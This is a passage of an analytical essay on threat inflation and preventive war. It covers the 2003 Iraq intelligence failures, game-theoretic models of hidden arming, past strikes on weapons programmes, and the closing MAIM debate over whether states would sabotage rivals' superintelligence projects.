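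Constructivists study how national identity and shared values influence what a society fears and which arguments it will listen to. Domestic-political explanations focus on who gains from inflating a threat. A president may want support for a policy he has already chosen, an armed service may want a larger budget, and a candidate may not want to seem weak. Most scholars think several of these causes work together, but different causes call for different remedies. Training in probability would help a biased analyst but would not stop an official from exaggerating on purpose.

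Benjamin Friedman offers a domestic-political explanation of threat inflation. He thinks leaders usually choose a policy first and then describe a danger that would justify it. He also thinks scholars blame misperception too often, partly because this flatters them by implying that leaders need experts to judge threats accurately.

Friedman uses the economics of interest groups to explain why organisations get away with exaggerating threats. Suppose a weapons programme brings one company a billion dollars and costs each of 100 million taxpayers ten dollars. The company will hire experts and lobbyists to describe the threat the weapon is meant to counter, but no taxpayer will spend a week studying foreign missiles to save ten dollars. The public therefore hears mostly from people who benefit from alarm. Information about threats is also unusually hard for private citizens to check, because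 few have tools such as spy satellites. Friedman adds that organisations created to meet a danger outlast it, and may exaggerate more when it fades and their budgets are at risk.

Rival interests should correct some of this, but only when an organised group stands to lose from the exaggeration. If the army exaggerates an enemy to get more soldiers, for example, the air force may object for fear of losing the money. Friedman thinks such groups rarely stand to lose in the United States, which is so secure that even a failed war does most citizens little harm. Young men who faced the draft for Vietnam had good reason to study the case for that war, whereas Iraq was fought by volunteers and paid for largely with debt. His theory is better at explaining why American officials inflate threats so regularly than why they succeed on a particular occasion, and he says himself that alarmism rarely works.

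Even analysts with nothing to gain from exaggerating a threat can assume the worst. Lin argues in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* that this is most likely when information is scarce. Many analysts feel obliged to show policymakers the worst harm they could face, and policymakers tend to regard an assessment that admits great uncertainty as useless. An analyst who knows what weapons the enemy has, but not how skilled its operators are, may assume that they will make no mistakes. He knows his own side's failings and expects it to perform as it usually does, so an evenly matched enemy looks stronger.

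Lin's example is a remark President Lyndon Johnson made in 1967. Johnson said that satellite photographs alone had been worth ten times the $35 to 40 billion spent on the space programme. With the photographs, he could count Soviet missiles, and he had discovered that earlier guesses were "way off" and that the United States had been building weapons it did not need.

Small overestimates made out of caution also compound when probabilities are multiplied. Suppose the best estimates are a 50 percent chance that a weapon works, a 50 percent chance that its crew can use it and a 20 percent chance that their leader gives the order. Together, these give a 5 percent chance of an attack. An analyst who takes the top of the plausible range each time, say 80, 80 and 40 percent, gets about 26 percent. With the earlier strike threshold of 8.2 percent, this would change the decision from waiting to striking,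 though no single figure looks unreasonable.

### How far to believe an interested source

A listener can still learn something from an advocate, by asking how often that person would raise the alarm if there were nothing to fear. Suppose an advocate calls a threat grave 95 percent of the time when it is grave, and 80 percent of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2. If the listener thought beforehand that the chance of a grave threat was 10 percent, the advocate's warning should raise it to

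(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 11.7 percent

Suppose another source calls a threat grave 90 percent of the time when it is and 10 percent of the time when it is not. The same warning from that source has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise the probability of a grave threat from 10 percent to 50 percent. The advocate is slightly more likely than this source to give the warning when the threat is grave, but his warning is far less informative because he also gives it so often when the threat is not grave.

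An advocate's reassurance is stronger evidence than his alarm because he seldom offers it. If the advocate in this example says that a threat is not grave, the chance that it is grave falls from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. For the same reason, it is useful to check what people said before they had a policy to promote. Kaufmann quotes Rice writing in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be "unusable", because using them would bring "national obliteration". In February 2001, Powell expressed confidence that Iraq could be contained. In 1999 Pollack, who later wrote the influential book in favour of invasion, argued that there was no better alternative to containment. People may change their minds, but the attacks of September 2001 were evidence about al-Qaeda, not about whether Hussein feared American retaliation.

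Repetition can also mislead. It would take about thirteen advocates of this kind to raise a probability from 10 percent to 50 percent, and they would have to be independent, as warning instruments would. *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (Butt 2019) describes officials leaking a claim to a newspaper and then citing its story on television, which made one source look like two. Stigler suspects that repetition alone can convince people. By his account, the Bush administration had suggested that Iraq might be developing forbidden weapons, and by the time of the invasion most Americans believed that Iraq already had them.

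A government can mislead in much the same way while quoting only honest analysts. Suppose it has five independent reports, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, and publishes an alarming one whenever there is one. At least one of the five will be alarming 99.8 percent of the time if the threat is real and 83 percent of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is again about 1.2, so a listener who initially puts the chance of a threat at 10 percent should raise it only to about 12 percent. A listener who takes the published report at face value will raise it to 21 percent. If the other four reports were reassuring and the government had published all five, the listener should have lowered the estimate to below 1 percent.

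Readers should discount sceptics' claims too. Stigler offers a long list of questions for testing an alarming assessment, such as whether a foreign leader is making threats mainly to impress his own public. He says he has built in a bias against alarm, because most writing on national security leans the other way. His questions are useful, but readers should allow for this bias.

### The evidence against Iraq

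Kaufmann identifies four claims in the Bush administration's public case for war: that Hussein was too reckless to deter, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to having a nuclear weapon, and that he already had chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear claim mattered most, because only a nuclear weapon could frighten Americans more than the attacks of 11 September had.

The main physical evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was a set of aluminium tubes that some analysts mistook for centrifuge parts. In September 2002, Condoleezza Rice said the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear programmes, though experts at the Departments of Energy and State disagreed. Iraq had stopped using that alloy in centrifuges before 1991, the tubes had a coating that suited rockets, and the order was for 120,000 of them, far too many for a centrifuge plant. The International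 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors examined the tubes, considered it "highly unlikely" that Iraq could use them in centrifuges.

Kaufmann counts CIA analysts among those who doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that the CIA had been the theory's main advocate. Officials who cited the tubes were therefore repeating a real, though heavily disputed, judgement by their largest intelligence agency, which matters for deciding who was to blame.

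They had less excuse for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Kaufmann reports that the CIA looked into the story in February 2002 and told the White House it was not credible. One of the documents behind it carried the signature of a minister who had been out of office for eleven years. While Bush's staff were preparing his January 2003 State of the Union address, Robert Joseph, an aide to Rice, pressed the CIA's Alan Foley to approve the claim. Foley said it was not credible. Joseph asked whether the president could attribute it to British intelligence, and Foley eventually agreed that the British had reported it. Bush then told Congress that the British government had "learned" that Iraq had sought uranium.

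Britain's Butler inquiry later defended the British claim, saying it rested on other intelligence besides the forged documents. Even if Iraq had sought the uranium, it could not soon have used it in a bomb, because natural uranium has to be enriched first and inspectors had dismantled Iraq's enrichment equipment in the 1990s.

The most vivid biological claim, that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, came largely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who spoke to German intelligence. The Germans warned that he might not be reliable, according to Butt, but Powell presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. After the invasion, American forces found two trucks that fitted the description, but they were for filling weather balloons. In 2011 the defector admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

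The evidence of a link to al-Qaeda was even weaker. The claim that Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague depended on a single Czech informant. The FBI and CIA concluded that the meeting had not happened, yet Cheney called the report credible in September 2002. Abu Zubaydah, a captured al-Qaeda planner, had told interrogators that al-Qaeda's leaders discussed working with Hussein and rejected the idea, but the government kept his statement secret.

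The remaining claim was that Hussein could not be deterred. Pollack based it on seven decisions between 1974 and 1993 that he considered reckless, including the invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Kaufmann examines all seven and finds less recklessness. For example, eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the American ambassador told Hussein that her government had "no opinion" on disputes between Arab states, so he may have believed that the United States would not fight. In 1991, he did not use his chemical weapons after an American warning that many people took as a nuclear threat. Kaufmann reads some of these cases generously, since Hussein chose to start two wars in ten years. But misjudging whether another country will fight does not show that a leader would attack it knowing he would be destroyed.

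### The October 2002 estimate and the inspectors

Members of Congress, not the Bush administration, asked the intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the agencies hurriedly produced it before the October 2002 vote on war. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also thought Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons.

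According to Kaufmann, the administration published part of the estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it would not project a date for completing nuclear work "it does not now see happening". This was selective publication, as in the five-report example. Seventy-seven senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force, and many gave the nuclear danger as a main reason.

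Even the alarming estimates left time for inspections. In the autumn of 2002, the CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to produce enough material for a bomb, and the Defense Department thought five or more. British intelligence said Iraq could not build a bomb while sanctions remained effective. The chance that Iraq would use a bomb made from its own material during a few months of inspections was therefore close to zero. The administration answered that Iraq might buy the material abroad and finish a bomb within a year. Kaufmann considers this possible but unlikely, and notes that officials never produced evidence that Iraq was trying to buy weapons-grade material.

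IAEA inspectors returned in late 2002 and had visited 141 sites by 7 March 2003. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix's team, which handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, found only some banned short-range missiles and had them destroyed. Blix said that completing Iraq's disarmament would take months, not years.

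The nuclear finding was stronger evidence than the others because an enrichment plant is large and hard to move or hide, whereas a biological laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. Before the inspections, many experts who doubted the nuclear claim still thought Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons. They were wrong, but Kaufmann accepts that nobody could have been certain of that before the war.

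Cheney dismissed ElBaradei's finding on television, saying that his agency had consistently underestimated Hussein. He had a point about the years before 1991, when routine IAEA inspections had failed to discover Iraq's secret enrichment programme. But those inspectors visited only the sites Iraq declared, while later inspectors could go almost anywhere. Kaufmann points out that by 1997 they had found and removed the programme so thoroughly that the CIA's reports barely mentioned it.

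The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find the weapons after the invasion, reached much the same conclusion. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that he had found no significant steps towards a nuclear weapon since 1998, and in January 2004 he said of the chemical and biological stockpiles, "I don't think they existed." His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that autumn that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Duelfer also concluded that Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and had let Iran think he might still have some. There was therefore some danger, but it lay in what Iraq might build if sanctions ended, and the United States could veto ending them.

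### Why public debate did not correct the errors

Much of this evidence was available before the invasion. In a democracy, critics are supposed to expose weak arguments for war, and voters, who would bear the burden of a war, are supposed to listen. Scholars call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann gives five reasons why it failed in 2002.

For a decade Americans had debated whether they could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought they could. The administration shifted the debate to the danger of an Iraqi attack on the United States itself. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators believed containment would work and opposed an invasion, but 25 of them would support one to prevent a direct attack. An advocate of war could raise his support from 40 to 65 by getting the legislators to vote on that danger, without persuading anyone that containment had failed. Kaufmann compares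 this to the American politics of the 1850s, when slavery became the main issue and split a Democratic Party that had won most elections on economic questions.

His next two reasons concern the power of the presidency. The White House controlled which intelligence the public saw, and its statements carried more authority than its critics' did. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the international inspectors by 52 percent to 36 percent.

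The institutions that should have challenged the White House were also weak. None of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended hearings between July and October 2002 questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme. Journalists relied heavily on officials. A study of 393 people quoted in two weeks of network news about Iraq in early 2003 found that more than half were American officials and only 4 percent were Americans expressing doubt. The shock of 11 September also made people more willing to believe in new dangers and to accept any promise of safety.

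Some reporters rejected the charge of negligence. In an exchange with the journalist Michael Massing in The New York Review of Books, a *New York Times* reporter pointed out that his paper had reported ElBaradei's view of the tubes on the front page and in a separate article inside. That is a fair defence of the paper's coverage that day. It also supports Kaufmann's argument that publishing a correction is not enough if the White House can keep repeating the original claim.

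The polls Kaufmann cites suggest that the campaign had a smaller effect than he implies. Support for an invasion stood at 74 percent in November 2001, fell to about 50 percent in August 2002 and rose to 66 percent by March 2003, so about half the public was in favour before the campaign was fully under way. Support for invading without the UN or allies rose from 20 percent in June 2002 to 55 percent in March 2003, but it had already reached 45 percent in August, before Cheney's first major speech on the subject. The campaign may have mattered more in Congress, where the nuclear claim gave doubtful members a reason to vote yes.

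The political scientist Ronald Krebs disputed Kaufmann's account, and the two set out competing explanations in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Thrall and Cramer credit Krebs with the point that people usually cannot know at the time which interpretations of a threat are implausible. If so, they usually cannot apply Kaufmann's first sign of inflation until it is too late. This objection is strong for the chemical and biological claims, which many independent experts believed, but much less so for the Niger and Prague stories, which the government's own investigators had already rejected. It also doesn't affect Kaufmann's other signs, because a reader can spot a circular argument or a double standard without knowing whether the weapons exist.

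In Thrall and Cramer's volume, Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz offer a constructivist explanation of the Democrats' silence. After 11 September, nearly everybody accepted that the United States was at war with an evil that hated it for its values. Once Bush had placed Hussein within that story, leading Democrats could not find a way to oppose Bush that the public would accept as legitimate. Kaufmann also says that politicians feared looking weak, but he emphasises false information. In Krebs and Lobasz's view, better information might not have helped, because few politicians could have used it.

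### Pressure, bad analysis or another motive

The official inquiries put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies. The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported, but found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions about weapons. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements, and also found no such pressure. Robert Jervis, whose work on preventive war Stern and Wiener used, largely agreed. He thought the analysts had reasonably believed that Hussein was hiding weapons, as he had before, but had then interpreted the evidence to fit that belief without seriously testing another explanation.

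Jervis argues that the intelligence services of countries opposed to the war also thought Iraq had forbidden weapons, even though Washington could not pressure them. Butt replies that the French, German and Russian services were very sceptical that Iraq had rebuilt its nuclear programme. Both can be right, because the belief in chemical and biological weapons was widespread and looks like an honest error, whereas the nuclear claim was much more specific to the American and British governments.

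Kaufmann and Butt think politicisation was the main cause, meaning that officials shaped the intelligence, or its presentation, to suit a policy they had already chosen. Analysts complained to journalists that Cheney, Rumsfeld and their staffs had repeatedly pressured them. Rumsfeld's department set up an Office of Special Plans, which passed unverified reports directly to senior officials. Cheney and his aides often visited the CIA and asked what Butt calls a "barrage of questions". Tough questions can improve an analysis, but only if officials ask them about reassuring and alarming reports alike.

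The most quoted evidence is a British record of a meeting in July 2002, known as the Downing Street memo. Richard Dearlove, the head of British intelligence, had just returned from Washington and told Tony Blair that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In Kinsley and Danner (2005), Michael Kinsley objected that the memo does not show that Dearlove had heard this from anyone making the decisions, and Mark Danner asked who else the head of British intelligence could have been talking about. Kinsley is right that the remark is second-hand, but it came from an ally with good access and no obvious reason to embarrass the Americans in private.

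Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates what analysts wrote from what politicians said. The early inquiries looked mainly at the analysts, and the presidential commission had no authority to examine how officials used the intelligence. The Senate committee's June 2008 report did examine this. It found that public statements about Iraq's weapons had generally matched the agencies' judgements but left out their disagreements, and that the intelligence did not support claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that Blair's government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Bad analysis therefore explains much of the false belief that Iraq had weapons, but not the hidden dissents, the wording about Niger or the stories about Prague.

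Butt goes further and doubts that the weapons were the reason for the war. He notes that scholars who think the weapons were the reason rely on public speeches and memoirs. Such speeches are almost worthless as evidence of motive, because a government that feared Iraqi weapons and one that merely needed an argument for war would both have made them. Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons because it was the one issue "everyone could agree on".

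Butt argues that the United States fought to restore its reputation for strength after 11 September, and that defeating Afghanistan was not enough because it was too weak an opponent. On the evening of the attacks, Rumsfeld said privately that the United States needed to bomb something else to prove that it was "big and strong and not going to be pushed around". Later that month he proposed to Bush that the war should bring new regimes to Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)". Butt calls this a performative war, in which the fighting itself sends the message, so no concession by the enemy can replace it.

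The best support for the view that weapons were not the administration's main concern is how little interest it showed in resolving doubts about them peacefully. Between December 2002 and March 2003 it rebuffed several Iraqi offers made through intermediaries, including one to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search the country. Inspectors visited more than 500 suspected sites, including about three dozen that the CIA had suggested. Their clean reports should have reassured a government worried mainly about weapons, but they did not delay the invasion.

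But a leader who sincerely feared Hussein might have refused such offers too. If he thought Hussein would deceive the inspectors, or wait for them to leave and start again, a search would have seemed pointless. Duelfer's finding about Hussein's hopes for the future makes that fear less foolish than it looked when no stockpiles turned up. Most of Butt's documents come from Rumsfeld's Pentagon, and officials can want a war for several reasons. Butt concedes that the weapons motive is hard to rule out.

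The answer affects how to prevent another such war. If the analysts simply got it wrong, requiring them to weigh rival explanations should help. Kaufmann blames political control, and proposes fewer political appointees in the agencies and longer terms for their directors. If Butt is right, none of these reforms would have stopped the invasion, because its planners were not judging whether an attack was likely enough to justify striking first.

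### What the false alarm cost

Nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq by the time the United States withdrew at the end of 2011. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely. Iraq Body Count, a project that records civilian deaths from press reports and other documents, has counted roughly 200,000 from violence in the two decades after the invasion, but it misses deaths that nobody reported. Household surveys try to include those deaths. One by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, while another, published in *The Lancet*, estimated about 600,000 for almost the same period. A survey published in 2013 estimated about half a million deaths from all war-related causes between 2003 and 2011, with a very wide margin of error.

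The surveys disagree because researchers had to extrapolate from a few thousand households in a country where travel was dangerous and many families had fled. Deciding which deaths to attribute to the invasion is also hard. Stigler considers the invasion the primary cause of the rise of Islamic State, so he would presumably include many of those who died fighting that group or living under it. Others would partly blame the Syrian civil war and later Iraqi governments. Hussein would also have kept killing his opponents if he had stayed in power. The household surveys account for this only roughly, by comparing death rates after the invasion with those just before it.

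The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that the wars in Iraq and Syria had cost the United States about $1.8 trillion, and that caring for veterans up to 2050 would bring the total to nearly $2.9 trillion. Butt cites an estimate that the administration had expected to spend $50 billion. The project's estimate is not fully comparable with that figure because it includes interest, medical care and the campaign against Islamic State, but even an earlier estimate of $268 billion by 2005 was more than five times what the administration had expected.

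Kaufmann notes that officials played down the cost of the war as well as playing up the threat. They predicted a short, cheap occupation, and hardly anyone challenged them. John Quiggin warned about both misjudgements, and the underestimate of cost was very large. If a strike cannot provoke an attack, the probability of attack needed to justify it rises in proportion to its cost. If a 2 percent chance of attack seemed enough to justify a war expected to cost $50 billion, a war costing $1.8 trillion would have needed a 72 percent chance, even without counting Iraqi deaths.

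## How a readiness to strike changes what the other side does

A government that sets a threshold for striking first can change the probability it will later compare with that threshold. The calculations so far have assumed that the probability of attack doesn't depend on the striker's policy. But if the other state's leaders know that an enemy will strike once it puts that probability above 12.5 percent, they may abandon a weapon, hide it better or hurry to finish it.

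### A model of hidden arming

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analysed this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Earlier theorists had argued that a large, rapid shift in power could lead the declining state to start a preventive war. They usually treated the shift as given, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro pointed out that most such shifts come from military investment, which a government can choose not to make.

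In their model, the potential target moves first and decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which would take time to change the balance of power. The stronger state then receives intelligence that may reveal the programme, and either attacks or offers a peaceful settlement. If it does not attack and the target was arming, it later faces a stronger opponent. Each state knows the other's costs and aims, so the only secret is whether the target is arming.

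This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out the bargaining. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 100 to the target and costs 40 to build. A strike does 40 worth of damage to the target whether or not it is arming, and also destroys 80 percent of the weapon's value if there is one. The striker's figures, including the strike threshold of 12.5 percent, are the same as in the earlier inspection example, except that p is now the chance that the target is arming and L is the loss from letting it finish.

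If the striker can see everything, the target will not arm. It would spend 40 on the weapon, lose 40 in the strike and keep only 20 of the weapon's value, leaving it 60 worse off than if it had not armed. The striker sees that the target is not arming and does not attack, so the threat of a preventive strike keeps the peace without being carried out.

Now suppose the striker has only a 25 percent chance of detecting a real programme, but never detects one that doesn't exist. If it struck only on proof, the target would gain 60 three times in four and lose 60 one time in four, an average gain of 30, so it would arm. The striker can work this out too, so finding nothing no longer reassures it. But if it always struck, arming would waste the target's money, so the target would stop, and the striker would then have no reason to strike.

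Neither state can therefore settle on one course that the other could predict. The only stable outcome is a pair of odds at which neither can do better by changing its behaviour. With these numbers, the target arms 16 percent of the time, and a striker that has found nothing attacks 60 percent of the time. Governments do not roll dice to decide on war, but the odds describe how uncertain each must be about the other. A hundred such confrontations would on average turn out like this:

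| | Cases | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arming, and the striker finds out | 4 | 4 |
| Arming, and the striker finds nothing | 12 | about 7 |
| Not arming | 84 | about 50 |

About 50 of the 62 strikes are false alarms, even though nobody in the example has misread the evidence or exaggerated the threat. When the striker finds nothing, it correctly puts the chance of arming at 12 in 96, or 12.5 percent, which is its threshold for striking. Training analysts in probability would not help, because their estimates are already right.

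A more effective strike lowers the threshold, which makes striking more tempting, but it also makes arming less worthwhile. If a strike destroyed the whole programme instead of 80 percent of it, the threshold would fall to 10 percent and the target would arm only about 13 percent of the time. Nine in ten of the strikes launched without proof would hit a state that was not arming, compared with seven in eight before. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on a state that is not arming. Their conclusion is about the share of strikes that are mistaken. The number of needless strikes in the example falls, from about 50 to 34 in a hundred confrontations, because the target is less likely to arm and the striker needs to attack less often to discourage it.

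These results depend on several assumptions. The weapon must be worth building if nobody notices and not worth building if a strike is certain. The striker must prefer a war now to living with the finished weapon. Most importantly, the target must be unable to prove that it is not arming. In the example, if the striker could detect half of all real programmes, a promise to strike only on proof would deter arming, and the false alarms would disappear. Good inspections are therefore more valuable than they seemed when p was fixed, because they also change what the target does.

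Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched without conclusive evidence that Iraq was arming. The case fits the model only loosely, because a government that strikes when it does not know whether its rival is arming should welcome an easy chance to learn more, and the Bush administration turned such chances down.

### What strikes did to weapons programmes

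The example covers only one strike, but a real target can restart its weapons programme and may want the weapon more than it did before. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, a study for the US Army War College, examined past attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical programmes and found that limited strikes were generally ineffective.

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in June 1981, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Reiter argues that Iraq would not have been close to one even without the strike. Neither the reactor's design nor the low-enriched fuel France planned to supply was well suited to making plutonium. French technicians and international inspectors were watching the site, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had seen anything suspicious. Several Iraqi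 nuclear scientists later agreed, including Imad Khadduri, who called the idea of producing plutonium there "delusional".

The Israeli government had more reason to worry than this implies. France had already delivered some highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, and Iraq later tried to turn its reactor fuel into a weapon after invading Kuwait. Iraq could also have expelled the inspectors in order to build a bomb. But that would have ended its fuel supply and alerted other countries, so Israel would probably have had time to strike later on better evidence (a low h in the earlier inspection example).

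The raid may also have sped up the Iraqi programme. According to Reiter, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Jafar from prison, told him to produce a weapon quickly, and increased the programme's funding and staff more than fifteenfold. The war with Iran also gave Iraq reason to want a bomb, so the raid may not have caused the whole increase. But it clearly changed how Iraq ran the programme. Hussein moved the work to secret, scattered sites and took advice from the KGB on building them. Because everybody knew Israel had destroyed the reactor, he could pretend the programme had ended.

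Israel had therefore made Iraq's next nuclear programme harder to detect. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies made nearly a thousand air and missile attacks on Iraqi weapons facilities. They generally hit what they aimed at, but American auditors concluded that they had struck "only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets", because nobody knew where the rest were. Estimates of how long Iraq then needed to finish a bomb range from six months to several years. The inspections and sanctions that followed the war did far more to disarm Iraq than the bombing had.

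The Syrian case is more favourable to preventive strikes. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. The United States later identified it as a nearly finished nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it tried to build another.

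Even here, American analysts had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Partly for that reason, Bush declined Israel's request to bomb the reactor. Low confidence did not mean that a weapons programme was unlikely. Israel was probably right about the reactor's purpose, since it is hard to think of another use for a secret reactor with no power lines.

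Several things may explain why Syria did not respond as Iraq had. Syria depended on foreign help for its reactor, whereas Iraq had many nuclear scientists of its own and plenty of oil money. Israel also kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, so the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, could ignore it without public humiliation. From 2011 he was fighting a civil war. One success under such conditions shows that a strike does not always provoke a faster programme, but it offers little guidance on how a richer state with several hidden sites would respond.

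In most of the other cases Reiter lists, the target was far from having a usable weapon. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway to stop Germany from building an atomic bomb, which it probably could not have done in time. In 1998 the United States fired missiles at an alleged chemical weapons site in Sudan on weak evidence, and its strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 targeted a dormant programme. Reiter counts these attacks as failures, even where the missiles hit their targets, because no weapon was close enough to completion for them to delay.

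His list is short, and he cannot know what each target would have done without the strike. It also leaves out programmes that governments never started because they feared an attack, and the model predicts that a threat would do the most good in those cases. But the cases he lists suggest that e, the share of the loss that a strike averts, was often far lower than the planners thought. They also give little support to the idea that governments strike only when they have good evidence.

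Fear of retaliation has stopped some strikes. The United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities in the early 1990s, and a North Korean defector who had attended high-level military meetings put the chance that a limited strike would lead to general war at about 80 percent. This is one man's guess, but it is a rare attempt to estimate q. If he was right, and a strike averted 80 percent of the feared loss, the strike threshold would be at least 50 percent, however destructive North Korea's weapons were.

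### Why a state may appear to have weapons it lacks

A state that could be attacked over weapons it does not have has reason to let inspectors in, but it may also want another enemy to think it is armed. Duelfer found that Saddam Hussein let Iran think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. He was trying to influence two enemies at once, and the doubt that could deter Iran could also provoke the United States.

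Suppose Iran would have had a 20 percent chance of attacking an Iraq it knew to be disarmed, but only a 5 percent chance while it was unsure. If an attack would have done Hussein 500 units of harm, Iran's doubt spared him 75 units on average. If an American invasion would have done him 1,000 units of harm, keeping Iran in doubt made sense as long as it raised the chance of an invasion by less than 7.5 percentage points. Hussein could have been rational and still have lost everything by underestimating how much the doubt raised that chance.

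Openness has other drawbacks. Inspectors who learn where a country keeps its weapons also learn where it keeps its army, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspection teams in Iraq for spying. A state may also doubt that full disclosure would protect it from attack. In the example, the target suffers a strike 60 percent of the time even when it has done nothing wrong, so it gains less by not arming.

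Since the attack on Osirak, states with something to hide have buried and scattered their facilities, but a state that merely fears being bombed has good reason to do the same. An observer who ignores this will mistake secrecy for guilt. If 90 percent of arming states dig tunnels, and so do 60 percent of states that are not arming but fear attack, a newly discovered tunnel has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It raises a 10 percent suspicion to about 14 percent, which would be enough to trigger a strike if the threshold were 12.5 percent.

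Reiter suggests promising not to invade in exchange for substantial disarmament, which would make restraint safer, but it is hard to get the other side to believe such a promise. He counts Libya, which had recently given up its weapons programmes when he wrote, among the successes of diplomacy. Other governments weighing a similar offer will have noticed that NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

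### Striking a rival's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of preventive strikes to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that the only state with superintelligence could dominate all others, and that rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and extend, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centres.

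This is close to the situation Debs and Monteiro describe. The threat of sabotage might deter a bid for superintelligence if every government could detect a rival's bid in time, but governments that could not would have reason to attack projects that posed no such danger. Much of what an outsider can observe is ambiguous. Satellites can find a large data centre by its size, power supply and heat, but the same chips can train a dangerous system or run an ordinary chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states would have to learn to tell these uses apart.

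In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could track each other's AI progress accurately and quickly. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is in fact preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Missing a real advance is at least as easy, because new algorithms can improve a system without any new construction. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

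Nobody knows how often a saboteur would hit a harmless project, because there is no record to measure it from, but an example shows the effect of a low base rate. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence, and the available signs would flag 90 percent of such bids and 20 percent of ordinary projects. On average, 4.7 projects would be flagged, of which 0.9 would be real bids, so about four in five attacks on flagged projects would hit the wrong target. If only 2 percent of ordinary projects were flagged, this would fall to about three in ten.

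Even a government that correctly identifies a rival's superintelligence project would still be uncertain how dangerous it is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, since the other side could take countermeasures. If a suspected project had a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence, a 40 percent chance of then giving its owner a decisive advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the owner would use it against the striker, the chance of all three happening would be 6 percent. Rendall and colleagues also describe present measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same system and disagree about its chance of reaching superintelligence.

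*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without the authors' proposal. This is a fair answer to critics who imply that states would otherwise leave one another alone. Hendrycks and Khoja want to reduce the danger through inspections, talks about which projects are unacceptable, and responses that start mild and escalate. A mild first response suits weak evidence because a mistake does less harm.

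But a government will use mild sabotage on weaker evidence than it would require for a more destructive attack, so it will be wrong more often. The victim may not know that the attack was meant to be mild, or may already be tense. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to, as each would if it believed that being second meant permanent defeat.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose one fairly specific red line, AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. But this happens inside a company's computers and can come about gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do so much engineering. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and cannot be monitored, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Hendrycks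 and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague lines, as it has for cyberattacks on the American power grid. That may hold for attackers who know they are attacking, but a company building a large data centre for ordinary customers might not know it was approaching a line.

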